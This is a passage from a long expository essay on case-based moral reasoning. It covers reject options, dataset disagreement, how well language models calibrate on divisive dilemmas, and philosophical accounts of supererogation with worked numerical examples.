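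The conflict figure has other limits. It treats any two different verdicts as equally opposed, so "permissible" conflicts with "supererogatory" as much as "obligatory" does with "forbidden". Partly for this reason, conflict rises to 0.845 when all five of Nora's precedents take part. (Precedent E, the abandoned hospice shift, also tips the result to "forbidden" again.)

The rule also assumes that precedents are independent evidence. If Omar had ten precedents at 0.10 and ten opposing ones at 0.09, the conflict would be 0.398 and only 0.136 would remain uncommitted. That would be reasonable for twenty separate judgements, but not for ten copies each of two old rulings. A similarity of 0.80 also needn't mean that a precedent is a reliable guide 80% of the time. A programmer has to choose α and γ by checking how well precedents at various distances predict verdicts on cases that people have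 already judged.

### Withholding a verdict

A program that detects either kind of doubt can withhold its answer, which engineers call the reject option. C. K. Chow, in research on machines that recognise printed characters, worked out when this is worthwhile. Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the result for two possible answers in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. If w is the probability of the more likely answer, the best policy is to choose a threshold t of at least one half and withhold the answer whenever w is below t.

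The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with withholding one. Suppose a wrong verdict does 10 units of harm and withholding one does 2. If the likelier verdict has probability w of being right, giving it has an expected harm of 10(1 − w). This is below 2 only if w is above 0.8, so the judge should withhold any verdict that is less than 80% likely to be right.

Hellman and Raviv's formulas imply that a program with threshold t withholds at most e/(1 − t) of its answers, where e is the error rate of a program that always answers. If e is 10% and t is 0.8, the program could withhold answers in up to half of all cases.

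Chow's rule needs probabilities, which a case base doesn't supply directly. Hellman (1970), in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, studied a version that uses only neighbour counts. It gives a verdict only if at least k′ of the k nearest neighbours agree. With k = 5 and k′ = 4, Nora would get no verdict, since at most two of her precedents agree.

This rule detects when precedents disagree, but not when they are too remote from the new case. If Omar's two remote precedents had both forbidden telling the family, a rule with k = k′ = 2 would return that verdict without flagging any doubt. Denoeux therefore distinguishes ambiguity rejection, when the evidence points to more than one answer, from distance rejection, when the new case is unlike any stored case. A moral adviser could make the same distinction by setting one limit on the conflict and another on the uncommitted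 mass. It could then tell Nora that her precedents contradict each other and Omar that none of his are close enough to follow.

The message should affect what they do next. Omar can probably wait a week and look for better cases. Nora can't, because she will fail both her friend and the stranger if she stands on the road until someone resolves the conflict. Withholding a verdict does little harm when a program can pass the case to a human reviewer, but it does serious harm in Nora's situation, so she should set a lower threshold for reaching one.

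### When a split among judges counts as error

Statistical theory normally treats disagreement between judges as noise that no rule can remove. For example, Cover and Hart's *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (1967) bounds the error rate of copying the nearest precedent at 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate of the best possible rule.

Suppose judges split 60 to 40 on every case. The best rule always gives the majority verdict, but it still errs 40% of the time because a randomly chosen judge disagrees with it that often. Copying the nearest precedent errs 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, of the time.

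How disagreement is spread across cases also matters. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives the error of copying as the average of 2η(1 − η) over all cases, where η is the probability of one of the two verdicts on a given case. If judges all agreed on a fifth of cases and split evenly on the rest, the best rule would again err 40% of the time, but so would copying.

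Treating the 40% as unavoidable error makes sense if judges slip at random, or if the aim is to predict what an unknown moderator will decide. It can be wrong for moral questions, for several reasons:

- The description may be incomplete. Perhaps 60% of judges assume that Nora has no phone signal and the rest assume that she could call an ambulance. One more sentence in the description might then remove the whole split.
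- One side may be right. If the 60% are right about every case, the majority rule makes no moral mistakes at all, and if the 40% are right, it makes nothing but mistakes.
- The judges may belong to groups with steady but different standards. A program that knew which group it was serving might predict every verdict.
- The question may have forced a choice. If Nora may do either act, judges who have to pick one will divide, although nobody on either side has misjudged the duties involved.

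Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, describe a related ambiguity in programs that predict moral judgements. A prediction of 0.5 could reflect uncertainty about which verdict everyone will agree on, or confidence that people will split evenly. They replaced the single probability with a positive number for each verdict. The ratio of these numbers gives the expected split, and a larger total means more confidence in it. Values of 1 and 1 make every split equally likely, while 50 and 50 give a probability of about 95% that each verdict will attract between 40% and 60% of people.

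The change improved predictions slightly. Most of the gain seems to have come from training on all the judgements rather than only the majority verdict, since a simpler method that also used all of them did about as well.

### Four checks on a conflict

More calculation on the same scores won't reveal why two precedents clash. Somebody has to collect new judgements, and the following order starts with the cheapest:

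1. Have someone judge each precedent again without knowing the old verdict. This looks for error.
2. Look for a feature that separates the precedents and that the description of the new case leaves out.
3. Gather closer cases, to reduce ignorance.
4. Ask the same judges twice and compare their answers with each other's. This looks for disagreement.

Rejudging has to be blind because people try to be consistent. In Waldmann and Dieterich's pilot study, for example, participants who noticed that two bomb cases were similar applied their verdict on one to the other. So whoever rejudges B shouldn't see A or the old verdict on B, or know that anything about Nora depends on the answer.

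Adding even one judge greatly reduces the chance of error. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each judge has an independent 10% chance of being mistaken. With one judge, the chance that at least one of the verdicts on A and B is wrong is 19%. Two judges both get a precedent right with probability 0.81 and both get it wrong with probability 0.01, so a verdict they agree on is wrong only one time in 82. If the second judge confirms both A and B, the chance that either is wrong falls to about 2.4%. These figures don't hold if the judges share a prejudice or read the same misleading description.

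The next check is for missing details. A and B already differ in obvious ways, but Nora's case combines the injury from one with the promise from the other, so those differences can't settle it. She might ask whether another car is likely to pass soon, or whether her friend has hours or days to live. To test a detail, she could write two versions of her case that differ only in that detail and show them to different groups of people. If nearly all of them require the drive when the friend has days to live, and nearly all forbid it when the friend has only hours, the conflict came from an incomplete description. But any two cases differ in countless details, such as the colour of the car, and a judge who wants the conflict to disappear can always pick one. The detail should therefore make the same difference in other cases too.

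Omar's case obviously needs closer precedents. Nora's does too, because neither A nor B weighs a serious injury against a promise to the dying. Her uncommitted mass of 0.044 suggests otherwise, but high similarity to each of two precedents is not evidence about how they compare.

The most useful new cases, real or invented, would therefore contain both a promise and an injury. She could show people the earlier series of worsening injuries, keeping the promise the same. If their verdicts change abruptly at a cut that needs stitches, a broken leg is well past that point and she should drive. If their verdicts waver all the way from a broken wrist to a fractured skull, her case is in the middle of the doubtful range.

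The last check separates doubt within people from disagreement between them. Imagine that a large group of judges divides 60 to 40 over Nora's case. Perhaps 60% of them would always require the drive and the rest would always forbid it. Or perhaps each judge is torn, and would require the drive 60% of the time. The totals are identical, and so is the chance that two different judges agree, which is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. But a judge who answers twice will give the same answer 100% of the time in the divided group and only 52% of the time in the torn one. (The second question has to come late enough, or look different enough, that the judge can't just repeat a remembered answer.)

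If each judge is consistent but the judges disagree with one another, a separate case base for each camp might contain no conflict. Nora would then need to decide whose standards to trust, which she can't work out from similarity scores.

### What it means if a conflict survives

A genuine dilemma, in which neither duty overrides the other, becomes more likely if fresh judges confirm both A and B, no missing detail separates them, and people who consider much closer cases are each torn rather than divided into camps. These findings make error, ignorance and disagreement much less likely explanations.

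The result is evidence of a dilemma but not proof. People would waver in the same way if Nora's two options were on a par, if there were no fact of the matter, or if one duty overrode the other by too little for anyone to notice. The judges might also all be confused in the same way. The four checks rule out some other explanations, but not these.

The checks can also miss a dilemma. Everyone might agree that Sophie would do wrong whichever child she chose, so there would be no disagreement to detect. People might also agree on which of two wrongs is less serious and confidently recommend it. It therefore helps to ask about each act separately, or to add "both acts are wrong" and "either act is permissible" to the possible answers. This shows how people understand the conflict, but they may be mistaken, and a judge whose theory excludes dilemmas will never choose "both acts are wrong".

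### How often people divide

Researchers have collected many moral judgements on which people disagree, but mostly without applying these checks. *Scruples* contains 32,766 stories from r/AmItheAsshole with 626,714 judgements. Commenters could say that the story's author, the other party, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or that they needed more information. Some avoided taking sides. In one portion of the data, 8.9% of judgements were "nobody" and 4.8% were "everybody".

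Lourie and colleagues estimated that a predictor that knew exactly how opinion divided on each of these stories, but had to choose one label, would get an F1 score of only about 0.71, because no single label can match people who disagree. The best language models they tested scored about 0.30. On a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two briefly described acts, the models scored 0.78, and the estimated maximum was 0.85. The models' main difficulty therefore seems to have been following long stories.

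Half of the stories have eight judgements or fewer, which is too few to show that a community is divided. If 80% of a community held one view, about one in five random samples of eight members would still include five or fewer who held it.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) has a smaller set of annotations that gives a better idea of why people disagree. Three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about what would be best for the person described, with a kappa of 0.92. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But when they judged which act was preferable, kappa was only 0.32 in one set of answers and 0.36 in another, and any two annotators agreed on about two thirds of the dilemmas. They seem to have understood the situations in the same way, so misreading probably doesn't explain their different verdicts. The annotations don't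 show whether each person would have given the same answer again.

Experts can also argue well for opposite conclusions. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios, for which 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid. To check the criteria, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments about 30 of the cases, and another group argued for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which was not a statistically significant difference.

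This shows that the division in such cases needn't come from careless thinking. It doesn't show that the reasons on each side are equally strong, since the criteria mostly reward identifying and weighing considerations, not reaching a particular balance between them. Both sides can be argued well even when one has the stronger reasons.

### Whether models hesitate where people divide

A language model's uncertainty would save the expense of a survey if it appeared in the same cases where people disagree. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models on 687 clear and 680 ambiguous scenarios in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Most models chose the sensible act in the clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die.

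But several of the larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, clearly preferred one act even in the ambiguous cases, typically choosing it about 80% of the time. Four of these models also largely agreed with each other. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences had given these models firm views that carried over to hard cases. They had designed the scenarios to be ambiguous but had not measured how much people disagree about them, so the models' confidence may have been justified.

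They also asked every question in six forms, varying the wording and the order of the options. Some small models were confident each time but changed their answers with the form of the question. Averaging over all six forms makes such a model look undecided, so a single average isn't enough. The model's answers to the different forms also need to be compared with each other, much as a judge can be compared with itself.

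In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' moral judgements directly with people's. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, rewritten so that a model would be less likely to recognise them, and 51,776 human judgements, 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, they collected as many judgements from a model as they had from people, then compared how often the model and the people found the behaviour acceptable.

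Models matched people well where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters split almost evenly, the share of answers giving a particular verdict differed between models and commenters by an average of about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for a panel of different models. Chance accounts for part of this gap, since two samples of 32 from an evenly split population would differ by about 0.1 on average. But with an even split among people, a gap of 0.34 means the models gave one answer, usually "acceptable", roughly 84% of the time.

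The models' explanations also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. When Russo and colleagues had models reason from sets of values drawn in proportion to how often people mention them on a given topic, the match with human judgements improved by 64.3%. So a prompt can restore some of the missing variety, but someone must first survey people about similar topics.

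The dataset can't distinguish a dilemma from a disagreement, because Russo and colleagues kept only verdicts that the post's author was or wasn't in the wrong. Reddit commenters can also read each other's replies, so their judgements aren't fully independent.

Later work has found the same overconfidence in newer models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how often people's and models' answers lie near an even split. People scored 0.6, while Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored 0.2 or less. The much older Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people, at 0.5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern on the Moral Machine's driverless car dilemmas, where larger models side with the majority but far more uniformly than people do.

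*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model gave varying answers on a case, its verdict was also more likely to flip when someone altered the presentation. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Varying answers are therefore a moderately useful warning that a particular model's verdict is unstable, but they don't show whether people are divided. The four models in that comparison gave the same verdict as each other only 71% of the time on average.

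On this evidence, models are less certain about hard cases than easy ones, but their uncertainty understates how evenly people split on the hard ones. Models newer than Claude 4.5 may do better, but for now a model's confident answer is weak evidence that people agree, and even weaker evidence that a conflict has a right answer.

### Rankings and decisiveness

A programmer can remove a conflict by telling a model which duty comes first, but the model may not follow that ranking consistently. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten fairly small models with 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources and choices between humans, animals and robots. Without instructions, nine of the ten put avoiding direct harm to someone ahead of reducing total harm. Given an explicit ranking of norms, all ten changed their behaviour to some extent, but several didn't follow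 the ranking consistently, even one as simple as humans before animals and animals before robots.

Once someone has stated a ranking that settles the case, a wrong answer is clearly an error. The method can therefore catch a model that fails to apply its priorities, but it doesn't show whether those priorities are correct. Nora could settle her case the same way by declaring that injuries always outrank promises, but she would then have to explain why B was wrong or why it doesn't count.

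De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried instead to improve a model's judgement by rewarding good arguments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, they took dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Passing shows that the duties clash, but one might still override the other. A small model, Gemma 4, then wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, judged them itself and learned from the winners.

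The trained model became more decisive. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on the ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' survey 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. But when given the same conflict from each side, it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). It also accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

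Steady answers are therefore a poor test of judgement in a model trained to give them. If Nora asked such a model several times and always got the answer that she should drive, she might take this as a sign that one duty clearly overrides the other. She would learn more by having her friend's family describe the evening to the model and checking whether the answer stayed the same.

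## Obligatory, permissible and supererogatory acts on one scale or two

Nora's five precedents have four verdicts between them, and a weighted vote treats these as unrelated labels. Precedent D, where somebody gave up a holiday to nurse a sick stranger, therefore adds nothing to the case for driving, although helping was admirable there. One alternative is to order the verdicts from forbidden to obligatory and take some kind of average. Whether this makes sense depends on how the four verdicts are related.

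### Two questions about every act

A judge can settle most of a verdict by deciding whether it would be wrong to do the act and whether it would be wrong to omit it.

| Verdict | Is doing it wrong? | Is omitting it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Yes | No |
| Permissible | No | No |
| Supererogatory | No | No |
| Obligatory | No | Yes |
| None of the four (genuine dilemma) | Yes | Yes |

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of inferences about duty, gives the standard logical notation. OA means that A is obligatory, and PA means that A is permissible, in the wide sense that A is not forbidden. An act is "omissible" if it is not obligatory. "Permissible" has a narrower sense in Nora's precedents, where permissible acts and supererogatory acts are all omissible as well as permissible in the wide sense. In standard deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission,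 OA implies PA. An obligatory act can therefore never be forbidden, which excludes the last row of the table.

The two questions can't separate permissible acts from supererogatory ones, which differ in how good they are. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) distinguishes deontic categories, such as required and forbidden, from evaluative ones, such as good, bad and better than. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) adds that it is fairly clear when a duty has been fulfilled, while people can always pursue ideals of goodness further. Somebody who owes $50 and pays it has done everything the debt requires, but a larger gift could always be more generous.

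A definition of supererogation needs both kinds of category. "Right to do but not wrong to omit" is too weak, because it also fits having tea instead of coffee. "Praiseworthy to do but not blameworthy to omit" is closer, but praise belongs mainly to the person. We praise a frightened witness for telling the truth in court, although it was her duty, and we may not praise someone for an effortless favour. The encyclopedia therefore separates praise from merit, which belongs to the act. A supererogatory act has merit because it does some good that duty does not require.

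### Urmson's saints and heroes

The modern discussion began with J. O. Urmson's essay "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Moral philosophers had usually sorted acts into three classes: obligatory, permitted and prohibited. Urmson's best-known counterexample is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Nobody could have told him beforehand that he ought to do it, and no officer could decently have ordered it. His comrades didn't fail in their duty by staying where they were. But calling the act merely permitted would group it with trivial acts such as tying a bootlace.

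Urmson's other main example is a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. Pybus (1982) summarises the argument in *Saints and Heroes*: we couldn't reproach other doctors for staying at home, yet the volunteer deserves moral praise, so the traditional classes leave something out. Pybus then rejects this conclusion.

The idea is much older than the essay. The verb *supererogare*, meaning to pay out more than is due, appears in the Latin version of the parable of the Good Samaritan. Catholic theologians distinguished commandments, which bind everybody, from counsels of perfection such as poverty and chastity. They also held that saints' extra merit could help other sinners, and the Church came to sell indulgences on that basis. Luther and Calvin attacked both the trade and the theory. They believed nobody can do everything God requires, let alone more.

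### If an act is best, why isn't it required?

The grenade case leads to a paradox. If the soldier has more reason to save his comrades than to take cover, it is hard to see how taking cover can be permissible. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz traces the paradox to the principle that people must always do what they have most reason to do, which sounds hard to deny. If that principle is true, anything less than the best is wrong and no act is supererogatory.

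Some philosophers accept that people ought to do what is good and deny that any act is supererogatory. Classical utilitarians can say that people ought to promote the overall good, even in hard cases. Susan Hale argued that someone who could spend holiday money on relieving suffering in Africa has a duty to do so. The usual reply is that "ought" has two uses. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" recommends something, while "you ought to attend the faculty meeting" may impose a requirement. The goodness of an act supports a recommendation, but showing that a particular person must do it requires a further argument.

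People who perform heroic acts often report that they only did what they had to, which makes it harder to class those acts as supererogatory. They could be modest or mistaken. *Morality Demands More Of You The Better You Are* (2025) suggests instead that they are right about themselves, because morality requires more of more virtuous people. A case base would then have to describe the agent's character, since the same rescue could be obligatory for one person and supererogatory for another. However, this view has the odd consequence that people could reduce their duties by becoming worse.

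A more common explanation is the burden on the agent. John Rawls held that supererogatory acts would normally be required if not for the loss or risk involved. This fits the grenade case well but small favours badly, since lending a neighbour a ladder is almost no burden and still seems optional. We would also need to explain why a burden excuses people from this act but not from others, such as the dangerous duties some soldiers have.

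Another proposal is that an act is permissible whenever it is good enough. But this allows people to do less good for no reason, as long as they stay above the minimum.

Muñoz concludes that moral status can't be "a number on a line". The leading solutions all add something that can justify an act without requiring it. In some versions this is a non-moral reason, such as the soldier's interest in staying alive. Muñoz prefers what he calls prerogatives, which make an act permissible without giving any reason to do it. The soldier's prerogative over his own body doesn't make taking cover better, but it does make it allowed. The resulting rule is:

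An option x is obligatory if, for every alternative y, the reasons for x outweigh the reasons and prerogatives for y combined.

The verdicts depend on how large the prerogatives are, which the rule doesn't determine. Someone who thinks that people may refuse to give up a kidney but not a pint of blood has to build that judgement into the weights. But the structure explains how an act can be best and still optional, which no single ranking from worst to best can do.

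### One child, both or neither

The philosopher Joe Horton devised a case in which two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. But it seems wrong to save only one, because you could save the other as well without losing anything more.

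These two judgements are hard to reconcile, as Pummer (2019) explains in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither. But surely morality shouldn't discourage you from saving a child.

Muñoz's numbers show how the two judgements can both be true:

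| Option | Reasons | Prerogatives |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 |

The reasons for saving both (10) don't outweigh the reasons and prerogatives for doing nothing (11), so you may keep your arms. But they do outweigh everything in favour of saving one (5), because both rescues would injure you equally and the prerogative to avoid injury therefore doesn't favour either. Saving one is therefore wrong, although there is more reason to do it than to do nothing. Muñoz accepts that a wrong act can be better than a permissible one.

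Horton's own solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you can't cite the loss of your arms as a reason for not saving both, so you ought to save both. If you still won't save both, you ought at least to save one. Pummer points out that everyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so on this view no sacrifice that anybody actually makes for others would be supererogatory.

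Pummer instead rejects the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". In another example, someone can save a hundred children by dying in a pit of hot coals, or die in the same way and save both the hundred children and another child's foot. It is permissible to do neither, but it is wrong to save the children and not the foot for no reason. Yet it would be absurd to tell a person who won't save the foot that the hundred children must die. Pummer says that such a person has a conditional permission to do the next best thing, given that they aren't going to do the best.

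The verdict on an act can depend on the other options available, and this is a serious problem for anyone who stores verdicts on acts. If only one child is in danger, giving up your arms to save that child is supererogatory. If you could also save a second child with no further sacrifice, saving only the first becomes forbidden. A similarity score based on the injury, the sacrifice and the child would hardly change. Artificial agents that learn from simulated situations face a similar risk, according to *Accounting for Context* (2026), because an act that was obligatory in the simulation can be supererogatory once other options are available.

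The verdict on Nora also depends on her options. Suppose her phone works and an ambulance could reach the stranger in ten minutes. The broken leg, the promise and the dying friend are unchanged, but the drive would now break the promise for very little gain. So the description of a precedent should list what else the person could have done.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Claire Benn's proposed definition of supererogation, under which a supererogatory act must be better than some permissible alternative and at least as good as every permissible alternative that involves no greater sacrifice for the agent. Saving one child fails this test if the agent could save both with the same sacrifice, but passes if only one child is in danger.

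### The least one can do

The logician Paul McNamara worked out how to represent acts that go beyond duty. In *Making room for going beyond the call* (1996), he objected to earlier accounts that had no place for such acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* illustrates his logic with an example in which I have to contact you on business and can do so by email, by phone or in person. In the example, a call is better than an email, and a visit is better still.

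The logic considers every course of action that breaks no duty, and ranks these acceptable courses from least to most good.

| Status of an act | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Every acceptable course includes it | Contacting you |
| Part of the minimum | Every lowest-ranked acceptable course includes it | Sending an email |
| Part of the maximum | Every highest-ranked acceptable course includes it | Visiting you |
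| Beyond the minimum | Some acceptable course includes it, but no lowest-ranked one does | Calling or visiting |
| Indifferent | At every rank, some acceptable courses include it and others don't | Wearing a blue shirt |

Emailing, visiting and wearing a blue shirt are all optional, but only the shirt is a matter of indifference. The traditional three classes lose this distinction by putting all three acts under "permitted", as does a case base that labels both the email and the shirt "permissible".

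The logic also gives "must" and "ought" different meanings. I must contact you because every acceptable course of action includes contacting you, while I ought to visit you because the best courses include a visit. McNamara argues in *Must I Do What I Ought?* that we don't always have to do what we ought to do, and claims that most twentieth-century ethics and deontic logic wrongly assumed we do. Harman (2015), in *Morality Within the Realm of the Morally Permissible*, argues for a related category, the permissible moral mistake. Someone makes one by failing to do what she should have done for purely moral reasons, although morality didn't require it.

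Going beyond the minimum isn't quite the same as doing something supererogatory, because a visit may exceed the minimum even if I make it only because I want a free lunch. The logic ranks courses of action but has no symbols for praise or blame, so a judge who thinks supererogation depends on motive has to add something to it.

McNamara's framework is also meant for situations without conflicting duties. If Nora faces a genuine dilemma, she has no acceptable course of action, so every act trivially meets the condition for being obligatory. The framework can describe how D differs from C, but not a conflict between A and B.

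### Averages and medians

Suppose Nora numbers the verdicts anyway, with forbidden as −1, permissible as 0, supererogatory as 1 and obligatory as 2. She multiplies each precedent's number by its similarity, adds up the results and divides by the total similarity:

(0.80 × 2 − 0.78 + 0 + 0.30 − 0.25) / 2.53 = 0.34

The nearest verdict is "permissible". If she consults only A and B, the average is (1.60 − 0.78)/1.58, or 0.52, and the nearest verdict is "supererogatory".

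Neither answer is reasonable. Helping was required in case A and forbidden in case B, and neither case gives any reason to think that Nora is free to choose, let alone that driving would go beyond her duty. Averaging a strong reason to drive with a strong reason not to drive has given the same result as having little reason to do either.

The numbers are also arbitrary. If "obligatory" counts as 3, the average of all five rises to 0.66 and the drive becomes supererogatory. The order of the labels depends on what the scale measures. "Obligatory" ranks highest if the scale measures how strongly morality demands an act, but "supererogatory" ranks highest if it measures merit. With obligatory as 1 and supererogatory as 2, the average of A and B falls to 0.01, so the drive is merely permissible.

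A weighted median avoids the problem of spacing. Nora orders the precedents from forbidden to obligatory and adds their similarities until the sum passes 1.265, half the total. The two forbidding precedents bring the sum to 1.03, and C, the case of the missed concert and the stranded car, brings it to 1.43, so the median verdict is "permissible". C determines the verdict only because it is in the middle of the order, although its similarity is half that of A.

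### Methods for ordered labels

Statisticians call labels ordinal if they have a natural order but no fixed spacing. In *Fusing absolute and relative information for augmenting the method of nearest neighbors*, Tang, Pérez-Fernández and De Baets say that ordinal data sets are usually small, so they look for additional information to supplement the labels. A moral case base could supplement its verdicts on individual acts by also recording which of two acts people consider worse.

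Klaus Hechenbichler and Klaus Schliep developed a weighted nearest-neighbour method for ordinal labels in 2004. In their software, *kknn*, they distinguish continuous, nominal and ordinal labels. Averages suit continuous labels, and votes suit nominal labels, which have no order. For ordinal labels, a weighted median is the natural choice.

Kotsiantis (2006) takes another route and breaks an ordinal problem into yes-or-no questions, using only the examples near the new one. With the four verdicts in Nora's order, there would be three questions:

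- Is the verdict above "forbidden"? Her precedents answer yes with a share of 0.59.
- Is it above "permissible"? The share is 0.43.
- Is it above "supererogatory"? The share is 0.32.

If she follows the majority each time, the answers are yes, no and no, which again gives "permissible". Majority answers to questions of this form always give the weighted median.

These methods work well if the labels fall on a single scale. Toxicity ratings do, so a median would suit them better than Chen and Zhang's rule of choosing the most common rating.

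Hühn and Hüllermeier point out that ordinal methods assume the order of the labels also shows in how the examples are arranged. Moral verdicts only sometimes fit this assumption. As a rescue becomes more dangerous, it may pass from obligatory to supererogatory, which are neighbours on Nora's line. But in the series of ever worse injuries on her road, driving is forbidden at one end and obligatory at the other, and there need not be a stretch in between where it is first optional and then supererogatory. In the middle cases, both duties may instead be strong. In Horton's example, adding a child changes the same act from supererogatory to forbidden, skipping "permissible".

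### Counting two votes

A better method is to take a separate vote on each of the two questions. For every precedent, Nora records whether doing the act was wrong and whether omitting it was wrong. For each question, she then adds up the similarity of the precedents marked "yes" and divides by the total similarity of all the precedents.

| Precedents consulted | Doing it is wrong | Omitting it is wrong | Neither is wrong |
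|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |
| All five | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Only ordinary permissible acts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The middle row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

A conflict differs from a free choice in the evidence against each option. With A and B, about half the evidence counts against driving and the other half against not driving, whereas with an ordinary permissible act there is no evidence against either doing it or not doing it.

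A single scale can't distinguish a hard case from a trivial one. On the simplest scale, forbidden is −1, obligatory is 1 and the other two verdicts are 0, so the average is the obligatory share minus the forbidden share. This is 0.01 for A and B, and 0 for a choice between tea and coffee. The hard case differs from the trivial one in the size of the two shares, but the average reflects only the difference between them.

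But Nora shouldn't turn the shares back into majority answers. Neither share reaches a half across all five precedents, so a majority would deny that either act is wrong, and the verdict would again be "permissible". It is safer to call an act permissible only if both shares are small, and to report a conflict if both are large. The thresholds for small and large depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The shares are also the same whether the precedents are close or remote, so she still has to check the support.

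If every precedent has one of the four verdicts, the two shares can't add up to more than 1, because none of those verdicts makes both doing and omitting the act wrong. Their total can exceed 1 only if somebody judged a precedent to be a genuine dilemma. Suppose Nora finds a precedent G, with a similarity of 0.60, where the judges concluded that a nurse caught between a deathbed and a car crash did wrong whichever she chose. With A, B and G, the share for "doing it is wrong" is 1.38/2.18, or 0.63, and the share for "omitting it is wrong" is 1.40/2.18, or 0.64. The total is 1.27 because the judges in G found both choices wrong. With A and B alone, the total is 1 because the two precedents have opposite verdicts, which may or may not amount to a dilemma.

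### A separate question about merit

Nora needs a third vote to recognise supererogatory acts, on whether the act does good that duty doesn't demand. This vote matters only if the other two shares are small. Suppose C and D were her only precedents. The other two shares would be 0, and the share for merit would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The drive would be optional, with some evidence that it would also be to her credit.

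Merit is the only part of a verdict that can sensibly be averaged. Goodness comes in degrees, and few people would object to calling an act moderately generous because it resembles both a very generous act and a neutral one. Averaging "you must" and "you must not" makes no sense unless rightness also comes in degrees.

The merit question should also allow negative answers. Philosophers call an act *suberogatory* if it is bad but not forbidden, such as lingering at a restaurant table while others wait. The two questions about wrongness do not distinguish this from a morally neutral act such as wearing a blue shirt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the category may not be important, because it is hard to think of a truly vicious act that is permissible. But minor cases are very common, and a judge who advises people on everyday conduct will meet them more often than cases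 of someone falling on a grenade to save others.

### The scales in moral data sets

Many of the verdicts researchers have collected lie on a single scale. Social Chemistry 101, which Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released in 2020, is a large collection of everyday situations with rules of thumb about them. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which somebody reminds a co-worker who crashed into his car to pay for the repairs. The rule of thumb is that people who crash into someone's car should pay for it, and the recorded judgement is "You should".

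Crowd workers rated the actions in these rules on a five-point scale from very bad to very good, with "expected/OK" in the middle. Paying for the damage is clearly obligatory, but it is natural to call it "expected", which gives it the same rating as an act that is merely all right. The workers also rated how much social pressure people feel to do or avoid each action. Together, the two ratings could roughly separate duties from good deeds beyond duty, though pressure is a poor substitute for obligation because people have felt strong pressure to do things that were wrong.

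Delphi was a language model trained to give moral judgements. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combined Social Chemistry with several other collections. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it held 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Delphi answered in free text and also sorted acts into three classes, which amounted to good, discretionary and bad. The "good" class therefore included both keeping a promise and giving away a kidney, though the free-text answers might distinguish them.

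Researchers still use single scales. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked language models to rate acts from −10 (very morally wrong) to 10 (very morally virtuous). Such a scale is adequate for testing whether a model mixes up moral goodness with other kinds of value, but it would be unsuitable for a case base because a rating of 3 could mean a minor duty or a minor kindness.

Some questionnaires include statements directly about duty. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) includes the statement that a person is morally required to give up a leg if this is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency. Someone who disagrees may still find the sacrifice admirable. The two-vote method needs answers of this kind, which address only whether it is wrong not to make the sacrifice.

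### How people separate duty from going beyond it

The method also assumes that people can answer the questions separately. Earlier psychological studies had found almost no difference between judgements of wrongness and impermissibility. Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, suspected that those studies had used the wrong situations. They ran four main experiments, with 1,438 participants in all, about everyday choices in which every option was plausibly permissible. In one, a honeymooning couple are seated apart on a plane, and a passenger either agrees or refuses to swap seats.

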